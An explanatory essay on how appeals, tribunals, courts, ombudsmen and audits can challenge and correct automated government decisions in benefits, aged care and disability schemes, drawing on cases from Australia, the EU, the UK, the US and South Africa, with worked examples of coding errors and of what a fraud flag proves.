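# Reviewing automated government decisions: appeals, audits and the correction of errors and bias

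## What does automation change about appealing a government decision?

Government agencies use software to grant and refuse benefits, process visas, set levels of care and flag claims that look suspicious. An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or shapes so strongly that the official adds little. American agencies began using computers to help with such work in the 1970s, and by 2008 every US state had automated a significant part of its benefits administration, according to law professor Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008). In Australia, the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government* (2024) counted 46 instances of primary legislation that authorise automated decisions.

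People can usually challenge an automated government decision that goes against them. The processes for doing this developed around human officials working from files, and how well each one works for automated decisions depends on what it allows a reviewer to examine and change.

### Four ways to challenge a decision, and one way to check a system

Australia separates the routes for challenging a decision more sharply than many countries do, which makes its terms useful elsewhere. In an internal review, another official of the same agency reconsiders the decision. This is usually the first step, according to *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021), a study of what designers of algorithms could learn from administrative law. The second official can look at the whole file and change the result, but works under the same policies and often with the same program. The study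 also asks whether a review by algorithm would simply return the same decision. The same could happen when a human reviewer enters the same facts into the same software.

In merits review, an independent tribunal decides the case afresh on facts and law, and can replace the original decision. Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal, which opened in October 2024, says it takes a fresh look at the facts, law and policy, and any new information. *Decision-making powers in the Administrative Review Tribunal*, by the law firm Hall & Wilcox, lists the tribunal's three options under section 105 of its founding act: affirm the decision, vary it, or revoke it and then either substitute its own or send the case back. The tribunal can act only where a statute gives it the power, so some decisions never reach it.

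In judicial review, a court checks whether a decision was lawful but does not remake it. The judge asks whether the agency had the power it used and followed a proper process. If not, the court can order the agency to decide again. A decision that is lawful but mistaken, for example about a fact, will often stand.

An ombudsman is an independent office that investigates complaints about government and recommends remedies. It cannot overturn decisions, but it can examine how an agency runs a whole scheme as well as how it handled a single case. In October 2026 Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the responsible department had administered its aged-care assessment system unreasonably (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). Assessors could not replace the automated result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate. The government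 expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, said that it took complaints, the Ombudsman's investigation and a Senate revolt to make the government act, and that the fix covers only "clearly incorrect" cases (The Medical Republic, *No more Robodebt*, 2026).

Unlike an appeal, an audit examines a whole system against stated criteria and reports a finding. It needs no complainant, and it can measure how a system treats everyone it processes, including people who never thought of appealing. An audit alone does not compensate anyone. Lyons and colleagues think that individual appeals may leave problems such as discriminatory bias hidden inside an algorithm, and that an audit is better suited to finding them. The organisers of an American workshop on the subject put more faith in appeals, arguing in Lawfare's *Challenging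 the Machine* that a challenge to one decision can uncover a systemic error and save money in the long run. Both can be right, since a single appeal may expose a fault if the appellant gets far enough and someone in the agency then asks who else was affected.

### Kinds of software and what agencies do with it

The oldest kind of system applies coded rules. Programmers turn the conditions in a statute or policy into instructions, such as paying a set amount to a household that has a child and an income below a certain figure. The same facts always give the same answer, and a reviewer with the right records can retrace each step.

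Developers build a statistical model from past cases instead of the text of a law. They use software to find patterns in those cases and apply them to new people, often as a risk score, which is a number or class that ranks people by their estimated chance of fraud, error or need. A reviewer can recalculate the score, but there may be no section of the statute to check it against. If the system uses a language model, which generates text in reply to written instructions, a reviewer who runs the case again may get a different answer and learn little about the first one. Professor Jie Lu told an Australian Senate inquiry that generative AI can produce different content from the same input, whereas other machine learning models give consistent outputs (Parliament of Australia, *Automated decision-making*).

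Software of any of these kinds can make a decision, recommend one to an official, or select people for checks. American school systems, for instance, have enrolled children in free lunches by matching lists of pupils with lists of families on benefits, with no official involved. In the benefits systems that Citron studied in Colorado, Texas, California and Florida, eligibility workers signed off the software's recommendations. The US Federal Parent Locator Service selects people by comparing databases to find parents who owe child support, and passes the matches to state agencies for collection. One match wrongly identified a man as owing $206,000, and he and his attorney needed more than two months to convince the district attorney's office of the mistake.

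These roles are less distinct in practice than on paper. Workers in Colorado reviewed and finalised the computer's output, but the state still issued a vast number of wrong decisions. Citron attributed this largely to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output despite contrary evidence, and warned against overstating the difference between fully automated systems and those with a human in the process. With the Australian aged-care tool, an experienced assessor took part in each case but had no power over the outcome.

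### One wrong line of code

Suppose a city pays a heating allowance to households with an income below 1,500 a month, and by law a disability pension does not count as income. If a clerk types 1,900 instead of 1,090, one household loses its allowance, but if a programmer forgets to exempt disability pensions, every household whose pension lifts it over the limit loses the allowance every month until someone corrects the code.

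The programmer's mistake is a systematic error, a fault that recurs in every case of a certain kind because it lies in the rule, code, data or model. It also produces bias, a pattern in which a system's burdens or mistakes fall more heavily on one group, here disabled people, without adequate justification. The programmer did not mean to harm them. Bias can also arise when the code is correct. Associate Professor Alysia Blackman told the Parliament of Australia inquiry that it can come from poor or out-of-date data, or from data in which some groups appear too often or too rarely.

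If the city adds a program that flags households for hidden income, a flagged family that hid nothing is a false positive. The term covers anyone wrongly flagged, charged or refused, so it includes the disabled households as well. A false negative is someone the system should have flagged but did not, such as a family with a secret second wage.

People may appeal when a system wrongly flags them, but not when it wrongly passes over them, so appeals reveal false positives and rarely false negatives. Agencies have their own reasons to look for false negatives. Citron saw the danger of this imbalance in the American "No Fly" list, which relies on a program that matches air passengers' names. Officials might well study and repair the program if it missed a terrorist, but they would probably not do so because it had flagged a four-year-old boy, as it did. An agency that corrects only false negatives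 will steadily push its system toward more false positives.

### What is different for the reviewer

Colorado is the best-documented early example of repeated error. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than nine hundred incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. One denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast and cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorised. Another refused food stamps to people with past drug problems, against Colorado law. Citron put the total at hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. The error rate for food stamps was about 2.9 per cent before the system launched and 7.4 per cent a year after, compared with 5.5 per cent nationally.

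Automated systems can make errors faster than appeals can correct them. By one press estimate, the Colorado system made up to 11,000 errors a month, while hearings take cases one at a time. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel warns legislative drafters that automation risks producing many inaccurate decisions in a short period. Even if only a small fraction of the people affected appeal, the queue grows, and each hearing may go over the same fault as the last.

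Automation can hide the reasons for a decision, which an appellant needs to know in order to dispute it. Colorado's system could display no more than "Eligibility Denied", and one family received 71 conflicting notices about its Medicaid in six months. The system kept no audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each step, so the agency's own staff could not work out what had happened either. Citron illustrates the problem with a woman of sixty who loses her flat, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. The computer does not class her as homeless, which can lower her food stamps. The worker may have misunderstood her stay with her sister, a programmer may have wrongly excluded anyone who stays with relatives, or the result may have depended on a question in the program about whether she was a "beggar", which no federal or state policy called for. Neither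 she nor the person hearing her appeal can tell which explanation is right.

Some people do not learn that software was involved. Australia's information regulator, the OAIC, reviewed the websites of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions (*Australian Information Commissioner highlights improved transparency and integrity for government agencies*). Cyber Daily reported that only 17 per cent disclosed that they automated decisions.

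Finally, there may be no official whose thinking a reviewer could examine. Under the approach described in the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025), Australian statutes name a responsible person, usually the minister or the head of the agency, and treat the computer's output as that person's decision. This legal fiction gives an appellant somebody to proceed against, but the tribunal or internal reviewer may still be the first person to consider the case.

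### Citron's argument

Citron's article still explains well why these difficulties belong together. She observed that American law had long given people a right to notice and a hearing when an agency made a decision about them individually, but for general rules it replaced individual hearings with a chance for the public to comment on the draft. Software mixes the two kinds of decision. A programmer who mistranslates a policy in effect makes a new, unpublished rule for thousands of people, and each of them receives it as a personal decision with no explanation.

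Her most original point is that a court deciding whether to have code examined should count the benefit to everyone the code will affect later. US courts decide how much procedure a person is owed with a test from the Supreme Court case *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which weighs the person's interest and the errors that an extra safeguard would prevent against its cost to the government. Suppose, with invented figures, that an appellant wants an expert to examine the code at a cost of 40,000, and the expected benefit to that person is 400. A court that looks only at this case will refuse. But fixing a fault in the code also benefits people in later cases. If there are 3,000 of them, their expected benefit totals 1.2 million, far more than the expert costs. With an ordinary hearing, both the cost and the benefit recur in every case, so looking at one case gives the right answer.

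The arithmetic is correct, but the other 3,000 benefit only if the agency repairs the code after losing. Colorado took about two years to remove the rule on cancer patients, even though newspapers had reported it. A repair also doesn't help people the system has already refused. Citron called Colorado a worst case, but added that milder faults might be more dangerous because nobody would notice them.

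She also held that the procedures of the last century could not fix the problem, but the old law has since held up better than she expected. Angela Ferrari Zumbini compares many legal systems in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* (2026) and concludes that the traditional guarantees have survived in altered form. The duty to give reasons, for example, is becoming a duty to make the system's logic comprehensible. This is encouraging as doctrine, but the guarantees did not prevent Robodebt, the Australian debt-recovery scheme that a royal commission found unlawful.

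Many of Citron's proposals were practical. They included audit trails, training for hearing officers in the fallibility of computers, written reasons whenever an officer relies on a computer, and tests of the software on invented cases before launch and after every policy change. Some of these measures would give reviewers the records, skill and authority to disagree with a machine. The tests are part of auditing the system, which has to cover the cases that nobody appeals. Citron offers less for people harmed by a fault before anyone found it. To help them, an agency needs a procedure that can correct many decisions at once, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025) advises agencies to have one ready before they switch the system on. Its options include suspending the decisions, remaking them one by one, and waiving debts on a large scale.

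## What rights of review exist, and what can the reviewer change?

How much an appeal against an automated decision can achieve depends on four legal elements: notice that software took part, reasons for the result, access to a human, and a reviewer with the power to substitute a new decision. Legislatures grant these separately, and recent laws deal mostly with the first three. A person who has all three may still be left with a wrong result if the official who agrees with them has no authority to change it. None of the four helps unless the law recognizes that a decision was made.

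### What counts as a decision

In the European Union, the usual starting point is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to governments as well as companies. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A narrow reading would exclude most risk scores, because a score only informs a decision that someone else makes.

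The EU's Court of Justice rejected the narrow reading in its *SCHUFA* ruling (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that a loan applicant would repay, and a bank then refused the loan. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would owe the applicant no explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. Both were private firms, but a benefits office that nearly always follows a fraud score is in much the same position as the bank. The ruling does not settle how often an official must depart from a score before the score stops counting as the decision.

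In *Australian Broadcasting Tribunal v Bond* (1990), Australia's High Court held that a decision reviewable under the main judicial review statute must generally be final or operative, rather than a step towards a final decision. The Federal Court added a second requirement in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). A tax official had entered details into a template, and the program produced a letter that appeared to accept a lump sum in full settlement of a debt, including interest. Pintarich paid the sum, and the tax office then asked for the interest. The court held by two judges to one that the office had never decided to waive the interest, because nobody had gone through the mental process of deciding. Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought the law would have to adapt to automation. Statutes that treat a computer's output as a named official's decision avoid this problem, but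 only for the outputs they cover.

Australia's Job Seeker Classification Instrument uses a formula to turn an unemployed person's answers about matters such as work history, education, health and housing into a score for the risk of long-term unemployment. The score helps determine whether the person looks for work alone through a website or gets help from an employment service. Because the score does not grant, refuse or stop a payment, it is hard to describe as a final decision under social security law, and therefore hard to have reviewed.

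Suppose a man does not mention a mental illness, scores as low-risk, gets no caseworker and later loses a payment because he missed his obligations. He can appeal against the loss, and the tribunal can ask whether he had a good excuse. But the score that left him without a caseworker is not a decision before the tribunal. He can ask to answer the questions again, but the same formula will score his new answers. A court could still examine whether the agency acted lawfully, but it would not rescore him. Under the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, however, the score itself could count as a decision if the agency drew strongly on it.

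The threshold matters a good deal in Australia because the country relies more on merits review than on the courts or on public consultation before rules take effect, as law professor Terry Carney points out. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026), he lists the scope of the word "decision" among the problems legal writers have raised since Robodebt.

It can also be unclear whether a refusal shown on a screen is a decision that the applicant can challenge. Conticelli's *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals* discusses a hypothetical restaurant owner, modelled on a Dutch case, who applies online for a pandemic bonus and reaches a page stating that she does not qualify. The platform does not let her correct or resubmit the form. When she asks the responsible office, officials tell her that the page was the formal refusal. Legal experts from different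 countries gave varying answers to Conticelli's questionnaire on this point, but many accepted that the page could be a decision, which would at least give her something to challenge.

### Notice that software was used

Under the GDPR, an agency must tell people that it makes automated decisions covered by Article 22. This particular duty does not arise if an official takes a real part in the decision. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems by their level of risk, classes AI that authorities use to assess eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk. Its Article 26 requires whoever uses such a system to inform the person, even when the AI only assists with the decision.

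Australian guidance is about as broad but much weaker. The Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the federal government on technology, says in *Contestability* that agencies should notify people when AI has "materially influenced" an action with a legal or significant effect on them, and should explain how to challenge it. This includes cases where an official considers an AI recommendation before deciding. But agencies have been slow to disclose even whether they use automation. In the information regulator's review of 23 agencies, nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and none published a policy on its use, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The Attorney-General is now developing a framework for all federal agencies. In September 2026 Kate Chaney introduced a bill of her own, which would make agencies explain automated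 decisions to the people affected and generally bar them from automating discretionary judgements, according to the summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026).

In 2024 the White House budget office told US federal agencies to notify people whom certain AI systems had negatively affected. Its replacement guidance, memorandum M-25-21 (2025), dropped that requirement but kept a right of appeal. People who don't know that software was involved in a decision are unlikely to ask for a review of what it did.

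### Reasons

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice explained what counts as a useful explanation of an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she could require an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles that the credit company had actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a description of every step would not. If the credit company objects that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the customer's interests against the company's.

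An explanation of this kind helps most when the mistake is in a person's own data. A claimant who learns that she would have qualified with an income 200 lower can check the income on file. But she cannot tell from the explanation whether the programmer used the wrong income limit, and every other claimant's explanation will be based on the same limit. To find that error, she needs to see the rule itself and compare it with the statute.

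Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22, it covers decisions in which an official took part. Elsewhere, people mostly depend on older law. Australia's judicial review statute lets an applicant request reasons for a decision. In the US, the Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a state must offer a hearing before it ends someone's welfare payments, and that the decision-maker must state the reasons and the evidence. Those rules bind the states, which run many of the benefits systems where automation has gone wrong, whereas M-25-21 binds only federal agencies.

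### Access to a human

When a fully automated decision rests on a contract or the person's consent, Article 22 of the GDPR guarantees that person at least the right to human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. Governments normally rely on a third ground, a statute that authorises the automation. In that case, Article 22 requires the statute to provide "suitable measures" but doesn't specify them, so a benefit claimant's rights can vary from one member state to the next.

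Some legislatures have limited what agencies may automate. Conticelli reports that in Catalonia and Andalusia, only decisions that involve no discretion can be fully automated. An agency may let a program check whether an applicant meets fixed criteria, but an official must judge what would be best for the applicant.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22 from February 2026. It lifts the general restriction on fully automated decisions, though a stricter rule remains for sensitive data such as health records. Whatever the legal ground for the decision, people must now be given information about it and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. These safeguards cover a significant decision only if no human had "meaningful" involvement in it, and a minister can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. On paper,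 a British benefit claimant now has clearer minimum protections than under Article 22. But the Act also repealed a more concrete rule in the Data Protection Act 2018, which let a person subject to an automated decision under a statute ask the agency to reconsider it or to take a new decision that was not solely automated. The new text gives a right to contest a decision but does not specify what the agency must then do.

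In the US, M-25-21 requires federal agencies to offer timely human review and a chance to appeal the harmful effects of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with serious consequences. The duty applies "when appropriate", agencies can rely on their existing appeals processes, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirement. A comparable Canadian directive requires more human involvement for systems with greater impact.

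Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse an output. This is an unusually direct statement of what a human in the process should be able to do, and it would help the official making the original decision as much as a later reviewer. Researchers have tested in experiments whether people use such powers well.

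Article 14 does not apply yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. Article 86 is in a different chapter from these duties, but it covers only systems that the postponed chapter classes as high-risk. A claimant who invoked it before December 2027 would probably find it hard to argue that it applied.

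According to the Act's preamble, software that only carries out rules written by people is not AI, so the Act also does not cover it. Much of the software that refuses benefits or sets their amount works this way. The GDPR has no such exclusion and remains the more relevant law for this software.

### Power to substitute: the aged-care assessment tool

Review is of little use if the reviewer cannot change the result. In their 2018 guidelines on Article 22, European data protection regulators call for a reviewer with the authority and ability to change the decision. Ordinary appeal systems usually provide one. British and Australian tribunals can replace a benefits decision, as can hearing officers in American states. But a tribunal generally has the same powers as the official whose decision it reviews, and applies the same rules. If those rules require the official to accept a program's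 output, the tribunal may have to accept it too, despite its power to replace the decision.

In Australia, a human assessor using the Integrated Assessment Tool visits an older person and records answers about health, mobility, memory and daily life. A rules-based algorithm then places the person in a funding level, according to the national audit office's *Aged care single assessment system*. Since the tool became mandatory in November 2025, assessors have been unable to choose a different level. The government removed the earlier manual override against expert advice, according to a commentary in Aged Care Insite. Some people sought reassessment because their health had worsened, and the tool placed them in a lower level of support than before.

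A Senate inquiry heard that the department had received 834 requests for internal review of the tool's decisions, iTnews reported in mid-2026. The figure is evidence of discontent but doesn't measure the tool's accuracy, because it leaves out everyone who accepted a wrong result and includes people who may have received the right one. The reviewer could presumably correct a wrong answer, such as a record that a woman could wash herself when she could not. If every answer was right and the result still looked unsafe, the reviewer had no more authority over it than the first assessor.

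The tool's accuracy is still uncertain. Aged Care Insite's commentary notes that it combines 11 separately validated scales, each with its own error rate, and argues that these errors compound. They may, but errors in opposite directions can also cancel out, and nobody has published a study of how well the combined result predicts the care people need. A Senate hearing was told that the department never trialled the algorithm before launch, according to Aged Care Guide. The department, however, cites 22,000 live trials in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25. According to EconoTimes' summary of the Commonwealth Ombudsman's report, the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, which could reconcile the two claims. The Ombudsman did not test whether the clinical results were correct or establish how often they were wrong.

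The Ombudsman began investigating in April 2026 after complaints, and on 26 October reported that the administration of the system was unreasonable. The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission. One concerned routes to review, plain-language explanations and publication of the business rules and algorithms, and the other concerned an independent body to monitor automated decisions. The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman was not yet sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce a result. The report's main recommendation was legislation to let officials substitute a decision when the outcome was clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to a narrower procedure for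 complex cases.

The department argues that money for aged care is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently and fairly. If assessors could freely override the algorithm, two people with the same needs could get different funding because one had a more generous assessor. But consistency doesn't require a complete ban on overrides. An agency could require written reasons for each one and monitor how often each assessor uses the power. It could also treat a cluster of overrides as a sign that the algorithm handles some condition badly, which is information it loses under the present arrangement.

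The Senate has passed a bill to restore the power by letting qualified assessors vary the algorithm's output. Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on aged care, introduced the bill, and senators from several parties supported it. It would also require decision notices to include an explanation of how the tool was used, and it says the tool must "support, not replace" professional judgement. The bill had not passed the lower house when iTnews reported on it. No override had become law by late November, when a Senate committee called for immediate legislation in its interim report (Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*). The government has instead promised its exceptional-circumstances route for January 2027 and an independent review of the tool, due to report in the first half of that year.

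### Automating discretion: the disability insurance law

While this dispute was under way, the same parliament allowed more automation in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disabilities. The amending bill permits computer systems to make "evaluative determinations", which its explanatory memorandum defines as cases in which someone would otherwise exercise a discretion, make an evaluative judgement or form a state of mind. The last phrase seems to be a response to *Pintarich*. If the law can attribute a state of mind to a computer's output, nobody can argue that a lack of human thought prevents the output from being a decision. That could protect claimants as well as the agency, provided that claimants can get the decision reviewed.

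The government presented the measure as a way to handle "low-value, routine claims" that meet clearly defined criteria. There is a good case for automating such claims, because a program that checks an invoice against a price limit is faster than an official, is less likely to make a mistake, and leaves staff more time for harder cases. Edward Santow, a former human rights commissioner, and Sarah Sacher accept this in their article for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). But they object that the bill would also let a computer decide whether people could enter the scheme and what support they needed. These decisions often have no single right answer and require someone to weigh the person's circumstances.

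They also objected that review would become harder. A more senior official ordinarily reconsiders important NDIS decisions. For automated decisions, the bill replaced this internal review with a power for the agency's chief executive to intervene at their discretion. A person who asks for an internal review must get an answer, but the chief executive could choose to do nothing. Santow and Sacher note that in immigration, where a similar override replaces internal review, officials use it only in highly exceptional circumstances. The bill required the government to issue guidance on automation but did not specify what the guidance should contain.

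Weisenberger (2026) reports in *Robodebt encore?* that the Senate approved the bill on 18 August 2026 by 28 votes to 12, with 36 senators not voting, and that the lower house followed the next day. The agency's page (NDIS, 2026) confirms that the bill cleared parliament on 19 August and became law on 20 August, with some changes taking effect at once and others to follow over time. Weisenberger writes that the law "removes the right of appeal", a stronger claim than Santow and Sacher made in June, when they described the bill's effect on internal review. NDIS applicants have ordinarily had to complete an internal review before going to the tribunal, so losing that step could obstruct the tribunal route too, unless the law provides another way in.

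### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant shows that a right of appeal can still give applicants almost no chance to correct a computer's decision. The government created the grant in May 2020 for people without an income, and it now pays 370 rand a month to about 8 million of them. Under regulations of April 2022, people could apply only online. The system then checked their bank accounts and government databases, and in many cases the regulations treated its result as definitive. It refused applicants who appeared to have more than 624 rand a month, and any deposit could count as income, even a loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else.

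The legal scholar Mark Gaffley describes these checks in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) and links the online process to a fall in recipients from 16 million to 5.6 million by 2022. He is not a neutral observer, because his organisation, the Global Center on AI Governance, has joined the case as a friend of the court (Wits University, *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants*, 2026).

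Appeals were also online-only, which shut out the same people who had struggled to apply. The Institute for Economic Justice, the think tank that brought the case with the campaign group #PayTheGrants, also argued that applicants could not add evidence on appeal, so someone whose deposit was a loan could not prove it. The two organisations put the database error rate at 33 per cent and the share of rejected appeals at 99 per cent (Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal as state challenges*). These figures come from one side of the case, but if both are right, and if people who appeal are no less likely than others to have been wrongly refused, about 330 of every 1,000 appellants deserve to win and only 10 do.

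In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. It held that the system unfairly excluded people who qualified. The court ordered the government to accept applications in person, and to increase the grant and raise the income threshold over time. The ruling went further than any individual appeal could, because it addressed the rules behind all the refusals, but it did not decide any applicant's claim. Under South African law, an appeal ordinarily suspends such an order.

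The government appealed, and at the hearing on 25 August 2026 the Treasury warned that the expansion could cost up to 139 billion rand a year. The judges asked whether the government's kiosks and other assistance were enough for people without a phone or internet access (Damons (2026), in *South Africa*). The Supreme Court of Appeal reserved judgment. It had not ruled by 25 November, when officials told parliament that they could not complete a permanent income support policy until the court ruled (Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

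## What does a reviewer of automated decisions need to know?

A reviewer with the power to replace a decision still has to find out whether it was wrong, and an automated decision can go wrong in several ways. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) lists the main ones. Developers may train a model on inaccurate or biased data, or build a system that does not follow the law. The information about a person may be false, incomplete, or true but irrelevant. An official may misread a recommendation. A statistical tool will also get some cases wrong even if everyone does their job perfectly.

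These errors show up in different records, so a reviewer can check for them one at a time. It makes sense to start with the law, because finding that the software was used unlawfully can settle a case without anyone studying the model. The table lists six questions in the order a reviewer would ask them. The examples again use the city heating allowance, where a programmer forgot that disability pensions do not count as income.

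| Question | Record to ask for | What the reviewer might find |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law authorise this use of software? | The statute, and the document that approved the system for a stated purpose | The city approved the program to calculate allowances, but officials also use it to reject late applications |
| Does the code apply the law as it stands? | Rule specification: each legal condition written as an instruction, with its source and date | No instruction exempts disability pensions |
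| Were the person's data right and current? | Input log: each value the system used, where it came from and when | The income figure dates from before the claimant lost her job |
| What did the system output, and in which version? | Output log and version history | The refusal came two days before a corrected version went live |
| How often is it wrong in cases like this one? | Validation results: comparisons of the system's outputs with correct answers | Nobody tested the program on people with two pensions |
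| What did the official add? | Override log: each time an official accepted or changed an output, with reasons | The official confirmed 400 refusals in one afternoon |

In the lecture *AI and Public Law*, Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, says that an agency must first ask whether it has the legal power to automate a decision. British law usually lets officials make decisions that a statute assigns to their minister, but Sales warns that this permission may not extend to a computer. This matters less when an official takes an active part in each case. If no official does, and the statute gives the agency discretion, the agency may be "fettering" that discretion by applying a fixed policy without being willing to consider exceptions. The approval document matters because an output designed for one purpose may be legally irrelevant to another. For example, a score that predicts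 who will need help finding work is not evidence that someone has broken a rule.

Reviewers can sometimes answer the second question without reading any code. Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes, depends on what a person earns in each monthly assessment period. If an employer paid wages early because of a weekend, the system could count two months' pay in one period and none in the next, which left some claimants worse off. In *Johnson* (2019), the High Court held that the department had misread its own regulations. The judges said that their language could not be "distorted" to suit a design that may have been wrong in law (quoted in Alshehri, 2025, *Challenges in Reviewing Automated Decision-Making in UK Administrative Justice*). The Court of Appeal read the regulations differently in 2020 but still ruled for the claimants, because leaving such a predictable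 problem unsolved was irrational. Both courts could reach a result from the pay dates, the rule and the regulations. When a specification looks right but the result does not, a reviewer can ask the agency to run an invented case whose correct answer is easy to work out by hand.

An agency can answer the question about versions only if it can reproduce a decision when someone challenges it. Landau and colleagues therefore recommend keeping old versions of the software, including the parameters that a model learned in training. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) proposes public change logs, which would let the claimant in the table see that a correction came two days too late for her. A language model's answers can vary, so an agency that uses one also needs to keep the original output and the instructions that produced it.

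The official's contribution to a decision is the hardest thing to reconstruct afterwards. Sales thinks automated assistance can be lawful if the official can show meaningful oversight, the authority and competence to change the result, and consideration of all the relevant data. British courts are wary of new reasons that a decision-maker offers only after a challenge, and Sales would have them apply the same caution to decisions made with automated assistance, especially if the responsible official cannot explain the output. An override log provides evidence from the time of the decision, but if officials never override a system, it may be very good or they may have stopped checking it. The Digital Transformation Agency tells Australian agencies to have someone who can answer a court's or tribunal's questions about an action taken by AI, and that person will need the same records as the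 reviewer.

### What a fraud flag proves

Of these records, validation results are probably the least familiar to lawyers, and they are easy to misread. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent, and uses a model to flag suspicious ones.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 140 | 490 | 630 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 9,310 | 9,370 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

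Someone reviewing a claim that this model flagged needs to know what share of its flags are right, which is 140 out of 630, or 22 per cent. Most of the people flagged are honest because, although the model wrongly flags only 5 per cent of honest claimants, there are 49 of them for every fraudulent one. The supplier could truthfully describe the model as 94.5 per cent accurate, because it classifies 9,450 claims correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would be 98 per cent accurate.

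The flag is still informative. The chance that a claim is fraudulent is 2 per cent before screening, 22 per cent if the claim is flagged and about 0.6 per cent if it is not. A flag is therefore a good reason for an official to open the file, but a poor reason to stop someone's payments, because an agency that alleges fraud in a civil case normally has to show at least that fraud is more likely than not.

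The same arithmetic shows how much further evidence the agency needs. The odds of fraud start at 1 to 49. A flag is 14 times as common among fraudulent claims (70 per cent) as among honest ones (5 per cent), so it raises the odds to 14 to 49, or 2 to 7. Suppose an official then finds a payment into the claimant's account that looks like undeclared wages. If such payments are 20 times as common among fraudulent flagged claims as among honest flagged ones, the odds become 40 to 7, a probability of about 85 per cent. But if the model flagged the claim because of that same payment, the official has found nothing new and the probability is still 22 per cent. A reviewer should therefore check the "further evidence" in a file against the input log.

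Even 85 per cent describes a group of similar claims, while the law requires a finding about what this claimant did. To make that finding lawfully, the official would normally need to establish who made the payment, what it was for and which period it covered, and give the claimant a chance to explain it, since it might be a loan from a brother, for example. If the statute requires dishonesty, the official also needs evidence that she knew she had to declare the money. Sales suggests that the rule against fettering may confine AI to a supporting role in discretionary decisions, such as raising red flags for an official to consider in detail. A decision that cites only the flag lacks that detailed consideration.

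The figure of 22 per cent is also an average. Suppose 1,000 of the honest claimants are self-employed, and the model flags 200 of them because their income is irregular. If it also flags 14 self-employed people who committed fraud, only 14 of the 214 flags in this group are right, or 7 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for everyone else. The figure also depends on how common fraud is. If an agency used the same model on a scheme where 1 per cent of claims were fraudulent, about 12 per cent of its flags would be right. So a reviewer has to ask which claimants the model was validated on, and when. All these figures assume that somebody knows which claims are fraudulent, which requires checking a sample that includes unflagged claims.

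### What an explanation of the model can show

An agency that has to justify a flag may explain the model instead of giving evidence about the claim. A common form of explanation is a list of feature weights, which show how much each piece of information raised or lowered the score. For example, a simple model might add 30 points for a recent change of address, 25 for irregular income and 10 for a late form, and flag anyone who reaches 60. A claimant with all three would score 65. If she has not moved and a clerk mixed up two files, her correct score is 35 and she should not have been flagged. A reviewer can use the weights to find such errors, and they can also show that a model relies on information the law forbids it to consider.

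But a model trained on wrongly labelled cases would also produce a tidy list of points. A reviewer cannot tell from the weights 30, 25 and 10 that only 22 per cent of flags are right, or whether the law permits an official to treat moving house as a sign of dishonesty. When a decision relied on a system, Sales would have a reviewing court examine whether the official considered four things: whether the inputs have a justifiable link to the purpose of the decision, how accurate the system is in live use, how important the factors outside the algorithm are, and how uncertain it is that the inputs cause the predicted outcome. Feature weights help with the first by giving the reviewer a list of inputs to ask about, but they help little with the other three.

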